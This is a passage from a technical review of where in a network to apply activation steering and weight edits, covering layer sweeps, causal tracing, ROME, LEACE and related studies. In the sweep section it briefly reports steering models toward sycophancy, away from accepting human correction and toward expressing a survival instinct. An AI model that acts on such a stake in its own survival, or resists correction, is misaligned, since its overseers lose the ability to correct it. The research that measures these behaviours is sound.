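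Layer 5 is just past the middle of an eight-layer network, so an edit can come too late well before the last layer. An edit can also come too early, as in another variant, which flips only the outermost two trapped discs. There, the same kind of edit worked at layer 5 but had little effect at any other layer. The two games stay compatible for many moves in this variant, and the network keeps track of both boards until about layer 5, where it selects one. The failure at layers 1 to 4 may partly reflect a poor vector, since probes at those layers barely distinguished the games. The researchers trained each network only once, so the exact layers may differ between training runs.

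Language models also sometimes draw conclusions in stages. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can name Yoko Ono. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, they could first decode the performer at layer 8 on average and the spouse at about layer 17. Replacing Lennon with another singer at layer 30 would probably not change the answer "Yoko Ono", although they did not try this.

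They showed that some wrong answers occur because the model runs out of suitable layers. They copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one, which let the model process it again. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly. This figure is an upper bound because it uses the best choice for each question, picked after seeing the results.

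*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer is often decodable at layers as early as the intermediate steps are. In Llama 3, on four-step questions, the answer became decodable before the first intermediate name. If the model reached the answer by a shortcut that bypassed an intermediate step, editing that step might have no effect at any layer.

### Input features and output features

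Sparse autoencoders offer another way to see how a layer's directions relate to the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which respond to particular words in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce particular words. For each feature, they first multiplied its direction by the unembedding to get the 20 tokens it most promotes. They then computed two scores:

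- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list.
- The output score is the rise in (1 − r/V) · p when they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,". Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

One experiment used a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both.

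One feature at layer 8 of the smaller model responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 promotes "hair". Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model describe a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and amplifying it further made the model write only "hair".

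Arad and colleagues found that discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of promoted words in the generated text. Among late-layer features alone, the gain was smaller, from about 0.8 promoted words per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. But both the output score and this measure of success count the words the feature promotes, so they favour features that act directly on the logits. A middle-layer feature that changed what the model inferred, affecting different words in different contexts, would score badly on both. The low scores in the middle layers are therefore weak evidence that edits there do little.

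Their test on AxBench, a steering benchmark, is less tied to particular words, because another language model judged whether each answer expressed the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. In the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, features with output scores of at least 0.1 were rated 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Without this filter, features did better at layer 31 (0.387) than at layer 20 (0.293). Good output features seem to be scarcer in the middle layers, but at least as useful when they exist. In the benchmark's published results, ordinary mean-difference vectors also did better at layer 20 (0.322) than at layer 31 (0.158).

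### Where a late edit is enough

The narrow effect of an edit in the last layers can be enough when the desired change is also narrow. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma 2-2B-it always wrapped its answer in a code fence, the marks that set off code in a document. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the unembedding row for the fence from the row for an opening brace and added the resulting direction at layers 20 to 25. The fence disappeared on all 32 test questions, and every answer was still valid and correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect. The content of the answer doesn't depend on the fence, so nothing computed in earlier layers had to change, and once the model had written the brace, the text it had already produced kept the rest of the answer in the new format.

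The same reasoning applies to banning or encouraging a particular word, to choosing how an answer opens, and to the confidence of the diffusion models that Rulli and colleagues edited, where the best layers were near the end. A classifier's last layers can also be a good place to edit if the concept bears directly on the label, because the few-tokens problem hardly arises with a short, fixed list of outputs.

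Output language is a less reliable example of a surface property. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied the hidden state at the last token of a prompt from a translation that Gemma 3 4B did well into one that it did badly. The state copied from layers 15 and 16 of 34 could switch the output to English, and one fixed vector worked equally well. Information about the sentence's content began to transfer at layer 17.

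The model did not settle on a specific non-English language until about layer 24. Sparse autoencoder features clearly distinguished related languages at that depth, but edits at the last token did not change which language the model wrote in. One possible reason is that the prompt names the target language a token or two earlier. An edit at the last token leaves that name unchanged, so the model can attend to it again as it writes each new word.

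## Layer sweeps: trying the same edit at every layer

The experiments so far help explain why an edit might fail near the start or end of a network, but they don't show which layer to use for a new concept in a new model. The direct way to find out is a layer sweep. Much of the standard advice about where to edit comes from sweeps, and their results depend a good deal on how researchers run them.

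### The procedure

A careful sweep has five steps:

1. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Use the training set to build a separate direction or probe for each layer.
3. At each layer, make the edit at several strengths. For a target-value edit, try several target scores instead.
4. On the validation set, measure both the target behaviour and some general ability, such as accuracy on unrelated questions. Choose the layer and strength that change the behaviour most at an acceptable cost.
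5. Run that one choice on the test set and report the result, good or bad.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They steered three models toward five behaviours, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). For each behaviour in each model, they tried 22 layers at five strengths, a total of 110 runs. They chose the layer and strength using 50 validation questions and reported accuracy on 50 others.

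Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer*, reduced the number of runs by sweeping in two stages. Each question offered two answers, one of which matched the target behaviour. Let B(α, ℓ) be the average probability of the matching answer after an edit of strength α at layer ℓ. Raj first tried every layer at strengths of +1 and −1 and found the layer with the largest B(+1, ℓ) − B(−1, ℓ). In the second stage, Raj tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 on the nine layers centred on that one. Each layer's score was the largest rise in B at any positive strength plus the largest fall at any negative strength. If the best positive edit raises B from 0.50 to 0.65 and the best negative edit lowers it to 0.40, the layer scores 0.25. For a 32-layer model, this takes 118 runs instead of the 256 in a full grid.

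Raj measured general ability only after fixing the layer, using three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. An edit strength was acceptable if, on all three, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within a set maximum loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Fixing the layer first saves work, but it could miss a layer where the edit is slightly weaker and does much less damage.

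### Published layer profiles

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) ran an early and influential sweep in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built steering vectors for seven behaviours from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same two-option question, but one ended with the answer letter that matched the behaviour and the other with the opposite letter. Each vector was the mean difference between the pairs' hidden states at the answer letter. They added or subtracted the vector at each layer in turn and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions.

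The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B version. The peaks were at similar layers for all seven behaviours but differed in height. At layer 13 of the larger model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 with no edit and 0.83 with the vector added. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability instead of raising it.

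An ordinary sweep uses a different vector at each layer, so a weak result at layer 5 could mean either that layer 5 is a bad place to edit or that its vector is poor. To separate these explanations, Panickssery and colleagues added the layer 13 vector at other layers. It had an even larger effect at some earlier layers than at layer 13, which suggests that poor vectors cause part of the weak results at early layers, although the vector was probably also larger there relative to the hidden state. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may already have used the information by then, much as the Othello networks stop responding to edits once they have computed the board state.

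*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) repeated this kind of sweep on two Llama 3 models, and Raj ran the two-stage version on four models with the same seven behaviours. In the table, depth is the layer's number as a percentage of the last layer's number.

| Model | Best layers | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | 42% | Panickssery and colleagues |
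| Llama 2 13B Chat | 14–15 | 36–38% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15 | 48% | *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 29 | 37% | *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 11–13 | 35–42% | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12–16 | 39–52% | Raj |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13–15 | 42–48% | Raj |
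| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17–19 | 63–70% | Raj |

The Llama and Mistral results agree fairly well, and Qwen2.5 is the clear exception. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the eight rows were independent, since every row uses the same kind of vector and Raj used the same question sets as Panickssery and colleagues.

The pattern mostly disappears with other kinds of edit. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested two methods meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities, without worked examples in the prompt. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples, and the experimenter adds it to the hidden state. A *task vector* is a whole hidden state from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the existing one. They tried both methods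 at every layer, one layer at a time, on 11 tasks and up to 36 models from 14 families.

The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Even with the best layer, strength and number of heads, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in only 52% of model-task pairs. Task vectors did so in 35% of pairs. Their accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across layers, so a poor choice of layer could easily make a workable edit look useless. None of the architectural features compared, including the number of layers and attention heads, explained which models responded.

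### Concepts that only seem unsteerable

A model can sometimes be steered on a concept even when a sweep finds no good layer, as Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They used 512 concepts covering fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert and attachments to particular places. For each concept, they learned a direction from the difference in hidden states between prompts with and without an opening instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage.

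Earlier work took the hidden state from a fixed token near the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt ends with a header, a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Only 10.3% of the fears were steerable using directions from the token that closes this header, compared with 74.5% using directions from the token that opens it, a couple of tokens earlier. For moods, the opening token did worse, with 72.5% steerable compared with 99% for the closing token.

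Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose the token separately at each block, taking the one that attended most to the opening instruction. This raised the share of steerable concepts to 78.2%, from 49.3% when they used the closing token at every block. They then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with graded ones, based on how strongly the token attended to the instruction in each prompt, and the share rose above 90%.

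The choice of blocks also mattered. On a sample of 25 concepts, the researchers scored every block by how consistently its chosen token attended to the instruction, then edited either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring blocks. Editing the highest-scoring blocks steered many more concepts. Because these edits changed several blocks at once, the results don't show which single layer is best. They do suggest that weak effects at every layer of a sweep can come from a bad direction, so it is worth trying other tokens before giving up on a concept.

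### How the edit method can move the peak

The clearest example of a peak that depends on the method comes from erasing part-of-speech information in BERT. In the amnesic probing experiments described earlier, Elazar and colleagues erased it in repeated rounds using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *LEACE* (2023) introduced a more efficient method of the same name and compared the two at each layer.

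The method rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. It is therefore enough to make the means equal. With 18 part-of-speech tags, the differences between the means span at most 17 directions. LEACE removes the concept from a hidden state x with

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean, W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part in which the class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that make the means equal, this one changes the hidden states least on average.

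To remove part-of-speech information from BERT's hidden states, LEACE deleted 17 of the 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left the part-of-speech tags slightly readable. INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Linear probes predicted parts of speech best at earlier layers. An experimenter who used only INLP would have concluded that BERT relies on parts of speech most in the middle of the network, rather than near the end, where the more precise LEACE edit had its largest effect.

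The fixed 20 rounds of INLP in the later comparison may have moved the peak, rather than INLP itself. Elazar and colleagues swept the layers with INLP too, but they stopped once the tags were nearly unreadable, and their largest effect when the word was visible was also at layer 11. The later comparison lacked a proper control for INLP as well, because its random baseline deleted only 18 directions. That is a fair match for LEACE, but INLP deleted 360.

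Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran matched controls. BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words was 94.1% before any edit. These are the accuracies after removing each property and after removing the same number of random directions:

| Property removed | INLP | Random match | LEACE | Random match |
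|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, INLP did less damage than deleting random directions, so we can learn little about the concept from its effect there. It passed the test for coarse parts of speech, the kind of tag used in the layer comparison. Part of INLP's effect at layer 6 may therefore be specific to the concept, but measuring how much would require a matched control at each layer.

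Choosing the layer by probe accuracy wouldn't avoid the problem. Probes peak in a different place, and their accuracy can vary too little across most of the network to narrow the choice much. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured probes at ten depths in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. From three-eighths of the depth upward, the chance that a probe ranked a positive example above a negative one varied by at most 0.04 for any model and concept.

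### Errors and remedies

Some sweeps use the same edit strength at every layer. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so this can favour an early layer even if a later one would do better with a stronger edit. Panickssery and colleagues used fixed multipliers and acknowledge that this could skew their choice of layer. However, they left each vector at its natural length for that layer, which may have partly offset the problem.

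The remedy is to tune the strength at each layer and to report the relative size as well. Raj defines this as

η = |α| · (length of the vector) / (average length of hidden states at that layer)

However, Raj's first stage still used ±1 at every layer. If a layer needed a strength of 2 and lay outside the nine-layer window, the second stage did not include that layer.

Multiple-choice scores are exact and take little compute, but people usually want to change what a model writes, and the format lowers the scores of very late edits. Hundia and colleagues balanced their questions so that the matching answer was A as often as B. An additive edit after the last block favours the same letter in every question, so it helps on half the questions and hurts on the rest. A multiple-choice sweep will therefore show almost no effect at the last layer for any behaviour, even though the same edit might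 usefully change how a free-text answer opens.

Results can also fail to carry over. Raj took edits chosen on multiple-choice questions and had a language model score the free-text answers from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | No edit | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in both directions as intended. The remedy is to run the sweep on free text, or at least to retest the best-scoring layers on it. Hundia and colleagues ran full sweeps on free text, and again the results depended heavily on the source of the vector. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors averaged over whole responses raised the score for expressing a survival instinct only from 0.39 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the best layer. Vectors taken just before the response began raised it from 0.41 to 0.99.

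It is also easy to overstate an edit's effect by choosing the best layer on the same data used to report it. Suppose an edit's true accuracy is 70% at each of 32 layers, and an experimenter tests each layer on 50 questions. The standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring layer would score about 83% on average, through luck alone. Using the same questions at every layer makes the errors similar, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

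Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using the same 50 questions on which they reported effects. I doubt this created their peak, because the curves for seven behaviours in two models peaked at similar depths, and Raj's separate test data supports much the same layers in Llama 2 7B. Reusing the questions may have made the reported effects a little too large. Da Silva and colleagues found low success rates even though they reported the best score over all settings.

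In their study of models that correct themselves under steering, McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B over layer 50 after seeing better results there, and that this could introduce bias. In Gemma-2-27B, they ran the experiments at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it produced more self-correction. Their count of restarts may therefore be higher than at a layer chosen in advance.

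A separate test set solves this, and the measured effect can be only slightly smaller there. Raj's chosen edits changed the probability of the matching answer by an average of 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the test data.

A sweep that plots only the average effect at each layer can hide inputs on which the edit has the opposite of the intended effect. If an edit raises the probability of the desired answer by 0.4 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest, the average gain is 0.12, which looks like a modest success. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one.

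*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports how often this happened for one type of vector, at the best layer for each of four tasks in three models. The share of inputs steered the wrong way ranged from zero, for sentiment at layer 21 of a Qwen model, to 71%, for refusal at layer 20 of the same model. It was at least half in six of the twelve cases. The paper recommends choosing the layer where this share is lowest on validation data. Reporting it next to the average at every layer would cost nothing extra. (The best layer can also differ between inputs, which no single choice can fix.)

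The remaining error is to mistake damaged output for successful steering. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* limited steering strengths to between −10 and 10 because its models produced gibberish beyond that range. Hundia and colleagues warn that a judge looking for hallucination may well give nonsense a high score, so they scored fluency separately and accepted a layer and strength only if more than 28 of 32 responses were at least acceptably fluent. The hallucination scores in Raj's free-text test look suspicious for a similar reason. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the score, as one would expect if steering in either direction made the answers worse.

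Comparing the edit with random vectors of the same length helps to detect whether its effect comes simply from damaging the model. In Raj's study, the steering vectors changed the behaviour by 0.124 on average and random ones by 0.001. Raj also tested random vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did, and these had almost no effect on the target behaviour either. So the multiple-choice effects were not simply the result of damage.

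The edits still did damage. With a budget of 1 percentage point, the best acceptable strength was zero in 32 of 56 cases (four models, seven behaviours and two directions). Of the other 24 edits, only 9 kept both their effect and the model's general ability on fresh data. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 edits did, and a budget of 5 points improved this only slightly, to 43 of 56. Ability fell more on tests that the budget did not cover. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, although most of the individual drops were too uncertain to confirm with 64 problems per test. Anyone editing a model who wants to preserve a particular skill should measure that skill during the sweep.

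### Editing in the middle, or at two-thirds of depth

The advice to edit in the middle comes partly from Panickssery and colleagues' sweep, where the effect peaked at about 40% of depth. Another version of the advice is to edit at about two-thirds of depth. *Steering Awareness* did this in all seven of its models, at 66% to 68%, and cites a 2023 paper on representation engineering by Zou and colleagues for the choice. That paper is weak support for a rule about single layers because, according to Davarmanesh and colleagues, it steered a range of layers together, such as blocks 8 to 32 of Llama 2 7B.

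For mean-difference vectors and multiple-choice questions about behaviour, a middle layer is a good first guess in Llama and Mistral models. Another of Raj's experiments suggests that edit size alone does not explain the peak. Raj added each behaviour's vector at seven depths, always at 20% of the typical length of the hidden state, and measured how much it changed the other six behaviours. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. The experiment measured side effects rather than the intended effect, and it pooled four models with different best layers, but a difference in relative strength would not easily explain such a sharp peak.

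Editing two-thirds of the way through the model suits Qwen2.5 7B, where that is layer 19, one of the best layers in Raj's sweep. In Llama 3 8B it is layer 21, but Raj's best layers for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B were 12 to 16, and in Llama 2 7B the effect of a fixed vector had already collapsed by about layer 17. The best layer for the vectors trained to improve mathematics was also later in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3.1.

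The right layer also depends on the purpose of the edit. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to report when someone had steered it, and repeated this at four depths. The model detected 35% of edits at both a quarter and half of its depth, 88% at two-thirds and 77% at five-sixths. Two-thirds was a good choice for detection, although it is a poor one for changing the same family's behaviour. Gemma 2 9B detected edits about equally well at half, two-thirds and five-sixths.

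Model size may also shift the range. Davarmanesh and colleagues' block scores were highest in blocks 5 to 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the middle-layer rule. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, high scores were mostly in the earlier blocks, with a second group at blocks 65 to 75 for some concepts. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, high scores were near the final blocks. These scores measure attention to an instruction, so they are only indirect evidence about where a single edit would work. The Llama 3 70B sweep, which peaked at layer 29, fits the earlier group.

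Outside this family of edits, the rule often fails. Function and task vectors shared no best range of layers, while edits to LLaDA's representation of its own progress and edits to output format worked well in late layers. In the Othello variants, the best layer depended on when the network finished computing the information that the edit was meant to change.

The rule also influences which layers researchers test, which limits the evidence for it. Hundia and colleagues swept only layers 10 to 31 because earlier studies had found weak effects outside that range. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, this leaves out the first ten layers and the last ten. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* did its main steering experiments at a single depth, about 44% of the way through the model. Studies like these can show that middle layers work, but not whether a layer outside the tested range would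 work better.

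## Causal tracing as a guide to the edit layer

A layer sweep finds a good edit layer by trial and error. Causal tracing is a way to find the layers that carry the relevant information, on the assumption that these are also the layers to edit. Most of the evidence on this assumption comes from edits to weights rather than hidden states, and that evidence gives it little support.

### Tracing one fact

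*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where language models recall facts. The procedure compares three runs of the model. The figures below are for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which was traced in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023).

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter saves the hidden state at every layer and token.
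2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. **Restoration run.** The experimenter repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean hidden state at one layer and one token. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

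tracing effect = (p restored − p corrupted) / (p clean − p corrupted)

If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51. Repeating the third run for every layer and token gives a map of the effect across the network.

The last token's state after the final layer determines the next word on its own, so restoring it always gives an effect of 1. High values near that point on the map are therefore weak evidence of where the model recalled the fact.

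Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They found the expected effect at the end of the prompt and another strong one at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. MLPs seemed to account for most of the effect at that token, since restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

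A single MLP adds little to the residual stream, so researchers usually restore the outputs of several neighbouring layers together, which makes it harder to tell which layer produced an effect. With a window of ten layers, the value plotted at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, and Hase and colleagues found that wide windows made the peaks for individual facts cluster at layer 5. Self-repair can also distort the tracing results.

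### From tracing to editing

Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed editing at the layer where restoration recovers the most. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one middle-layer MLP, so it is not a hidden-state concept edit.

ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a lookup table. For a given subject, the matrix receives a vector k and outputs Wk. To make it output a new vector v\*, ROME replaces W with

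W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v\* − Wk), which is v\*. The matrix C summarises the inputs that W usually receives, and including it keeps the change to other outputs small.

ROME finds v\* by editing an activation. It replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with trial vectors and uses gradient descent to find one that makes the model give the new answer. Because the later layers run during this search, gradient descent can make v\* as large as needed to change the output despite their effects. A probe-based edit is not optimized through the later layers in this way.

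To check the rule, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. But both results are averages over many facts, so they don't establish that a fact with a tracing peak at layer 20 is easier to edit at layer 20.

### Hase and colleagues' test

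Hase and colleagues made that comparison fact by fact in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model already completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. The four editing methods were ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over five layers), and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They edited at eight layers spread through the network and at layer 6, ROME's default for this model.

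Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

For ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should be positive, because facts with a large tracing effect at a layer would be easier to rewrite there.

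In linear regressions predicting ROME's rewrite score, the edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the edit layer raised the explained variation only to 94.8%.

Most of the 94.7% that the edit layer explains must come from the failure at layer 28, the last layer tested, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. ROME fails at layer 28 because it makes its change at the subject's last token, and no later attention block can carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

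This ceiling only partly explains the result. Success on reworded prompts varied much more, yet tracing raised the share of variation explained for ROME only from 27.9% to 30.3%. For single-layer fine-tuning, the edit layer alone explained 75.6% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding tracing raised this to 75.8%.

Another possible objection is that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit affects part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the ROME analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing raised the explained variation from 92.7% to 92.9%. They got similar results with GPT2-XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that sets clean MLP outputs to zero.

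### Overriding a fact from another layer

An edit at layer 6 can work on a fact that tracing places at layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because one layer can override what others contribute. Information about a fact builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and a strong enough change at one of them may outweigh the rest. On this view, many layers could hold a given fact, and tracing finds the ones that happen to hold it.

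They point out a difficulty with their own explanation. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer where information enters the residual stream should matter. ROME's search for v\* may partly resolve this, since it optimises the new output against the later layers. If so, overriding could be much harder for an edit whose size is set by a probe.

Overriding can also fail when the prompt changes. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to give new answers, then put text about the old answer in front of the prompt. In one test, ROME and MEMIT edits succeeded every time on the plain prompt, but when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came first, the model gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME and 53% after MEMIT. The researchers chose cases prone to this, so the rates on ordinary prompts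 are probably lower.

Xie and colleagues then copied hidden states from the run with the extra text into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying later-layer states at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one, and they traced this effect to particular attention heads. The added text names the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt. Either way, an edit that overrides a fact on one prompt does not necessarily remove the model's other ways of producing the old answer.

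### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Tracing may have predicted so little because replacing a fact is a different task from recovering one, so Hase and colleagues varied the editing task. In one of their examples, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" and the true answer is Spain. The table gives the largest rise in R² (the share of variation explained) among the four editing methods when tracing results are added to the edit layer as a predictor.

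| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest rise in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

Tracing predicted edit success best on fact forcing, the task most like tracing itself, and only when the editing method was fine-tuning. Even then, the edit layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 66.6%. Hase and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, made little difference.

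A small example suggests why the noise matters. Suppose hidden states A and B both carry a fact, and the later layers can produce the answer from either one. Noise destroys both copies, and restoring A recovers the answer, so A has a tracing effect of 1. But editing A in an ordinary run leaves B intact, and the model can keep giving the old answer. If the later layers instead need both A and B, restoring A alone recovers nothing, yet damaging A in an ordinary run is enough to lose the answer. Tracing can therefore point to a state where an edit fails and miss one where it works. With fact forcing, as with tracing, the noise has already removed the competing copies.

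### Agreement in LLaDA and disagreement in Dream

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared tracing with editing in diffusion language models. They studied LLaDA, the model from the experiments on τ, and Dream, a model built from the weights of Qwen2.5.

In both LLaDA and Dream, tracing pointed to MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token, as it had in GPT-2 XL. Park and Jo then used an adapted MEMIT to edit four neighbouring layers at a time, moving the window up one layer at each step. Across all windows, the rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

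Poor tracing is unlikely to explain the result in Dream. Switching off the MLPs and using a gradient-based estimate both ranked the layers almost the same way as tracing did (each with a correlation of 0.98). A weak tracing signal doesn't explain the result either, since Dream had clearer tracing peaks than LLaDA. Dream's tracing and editing profiles differed because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had dropped.

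Tracing could have led an editor to a good layer even if the rank correlation was low. If edits succeed 97% of the time at one layer and 96% at the next, the order of the two hardly matters, but it counts fully in a rank correlation. The best window in both models was layers 4 to 7, within the general region that tracing had identified. Still, Park and Jo chose their edit layers by direct measurement.

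The 0.98 in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could compare only average profiles. Tracing might well find the best region for editing facts in general without predicting the best layer for a particular fact.

Causal tracing can also point to the wrong token. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, the tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject. Edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the subject's last token.

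### Repairing damage from typos

Tracing has also been a poor guide to where a model can learn to correct its mistakes. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied models that fail mathematics problems when the text contains typos, scanning errors or similar noise. They measured three properties of the layers:

- **Sensitivity** is how much the noise changes the direction of the layer's average hidden state.
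- **Causality** is the share of failed problems that the model solves after the experimenter restores the clean hidden state at that layer.
- **Repair** is the change in accuracy on noisy problems after training an adapter (a small set of extra weights), usually in a window of five layers.

Restoring clean states at every layer should fix nearly all the failures. Labiosa and colleagues treated the causality results as reliable only when this full restoration fixed at least 80% of the failures, which it did in two of their five main models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. In those two, restoration tended to help least at the layers most sensitive to noise (rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.72). Restoration worked best in the early layers, from about layer 1 to layer 8.

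The adapters changed accuracy on noisy problems by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Layers with the adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 | −5.3 | not tested |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

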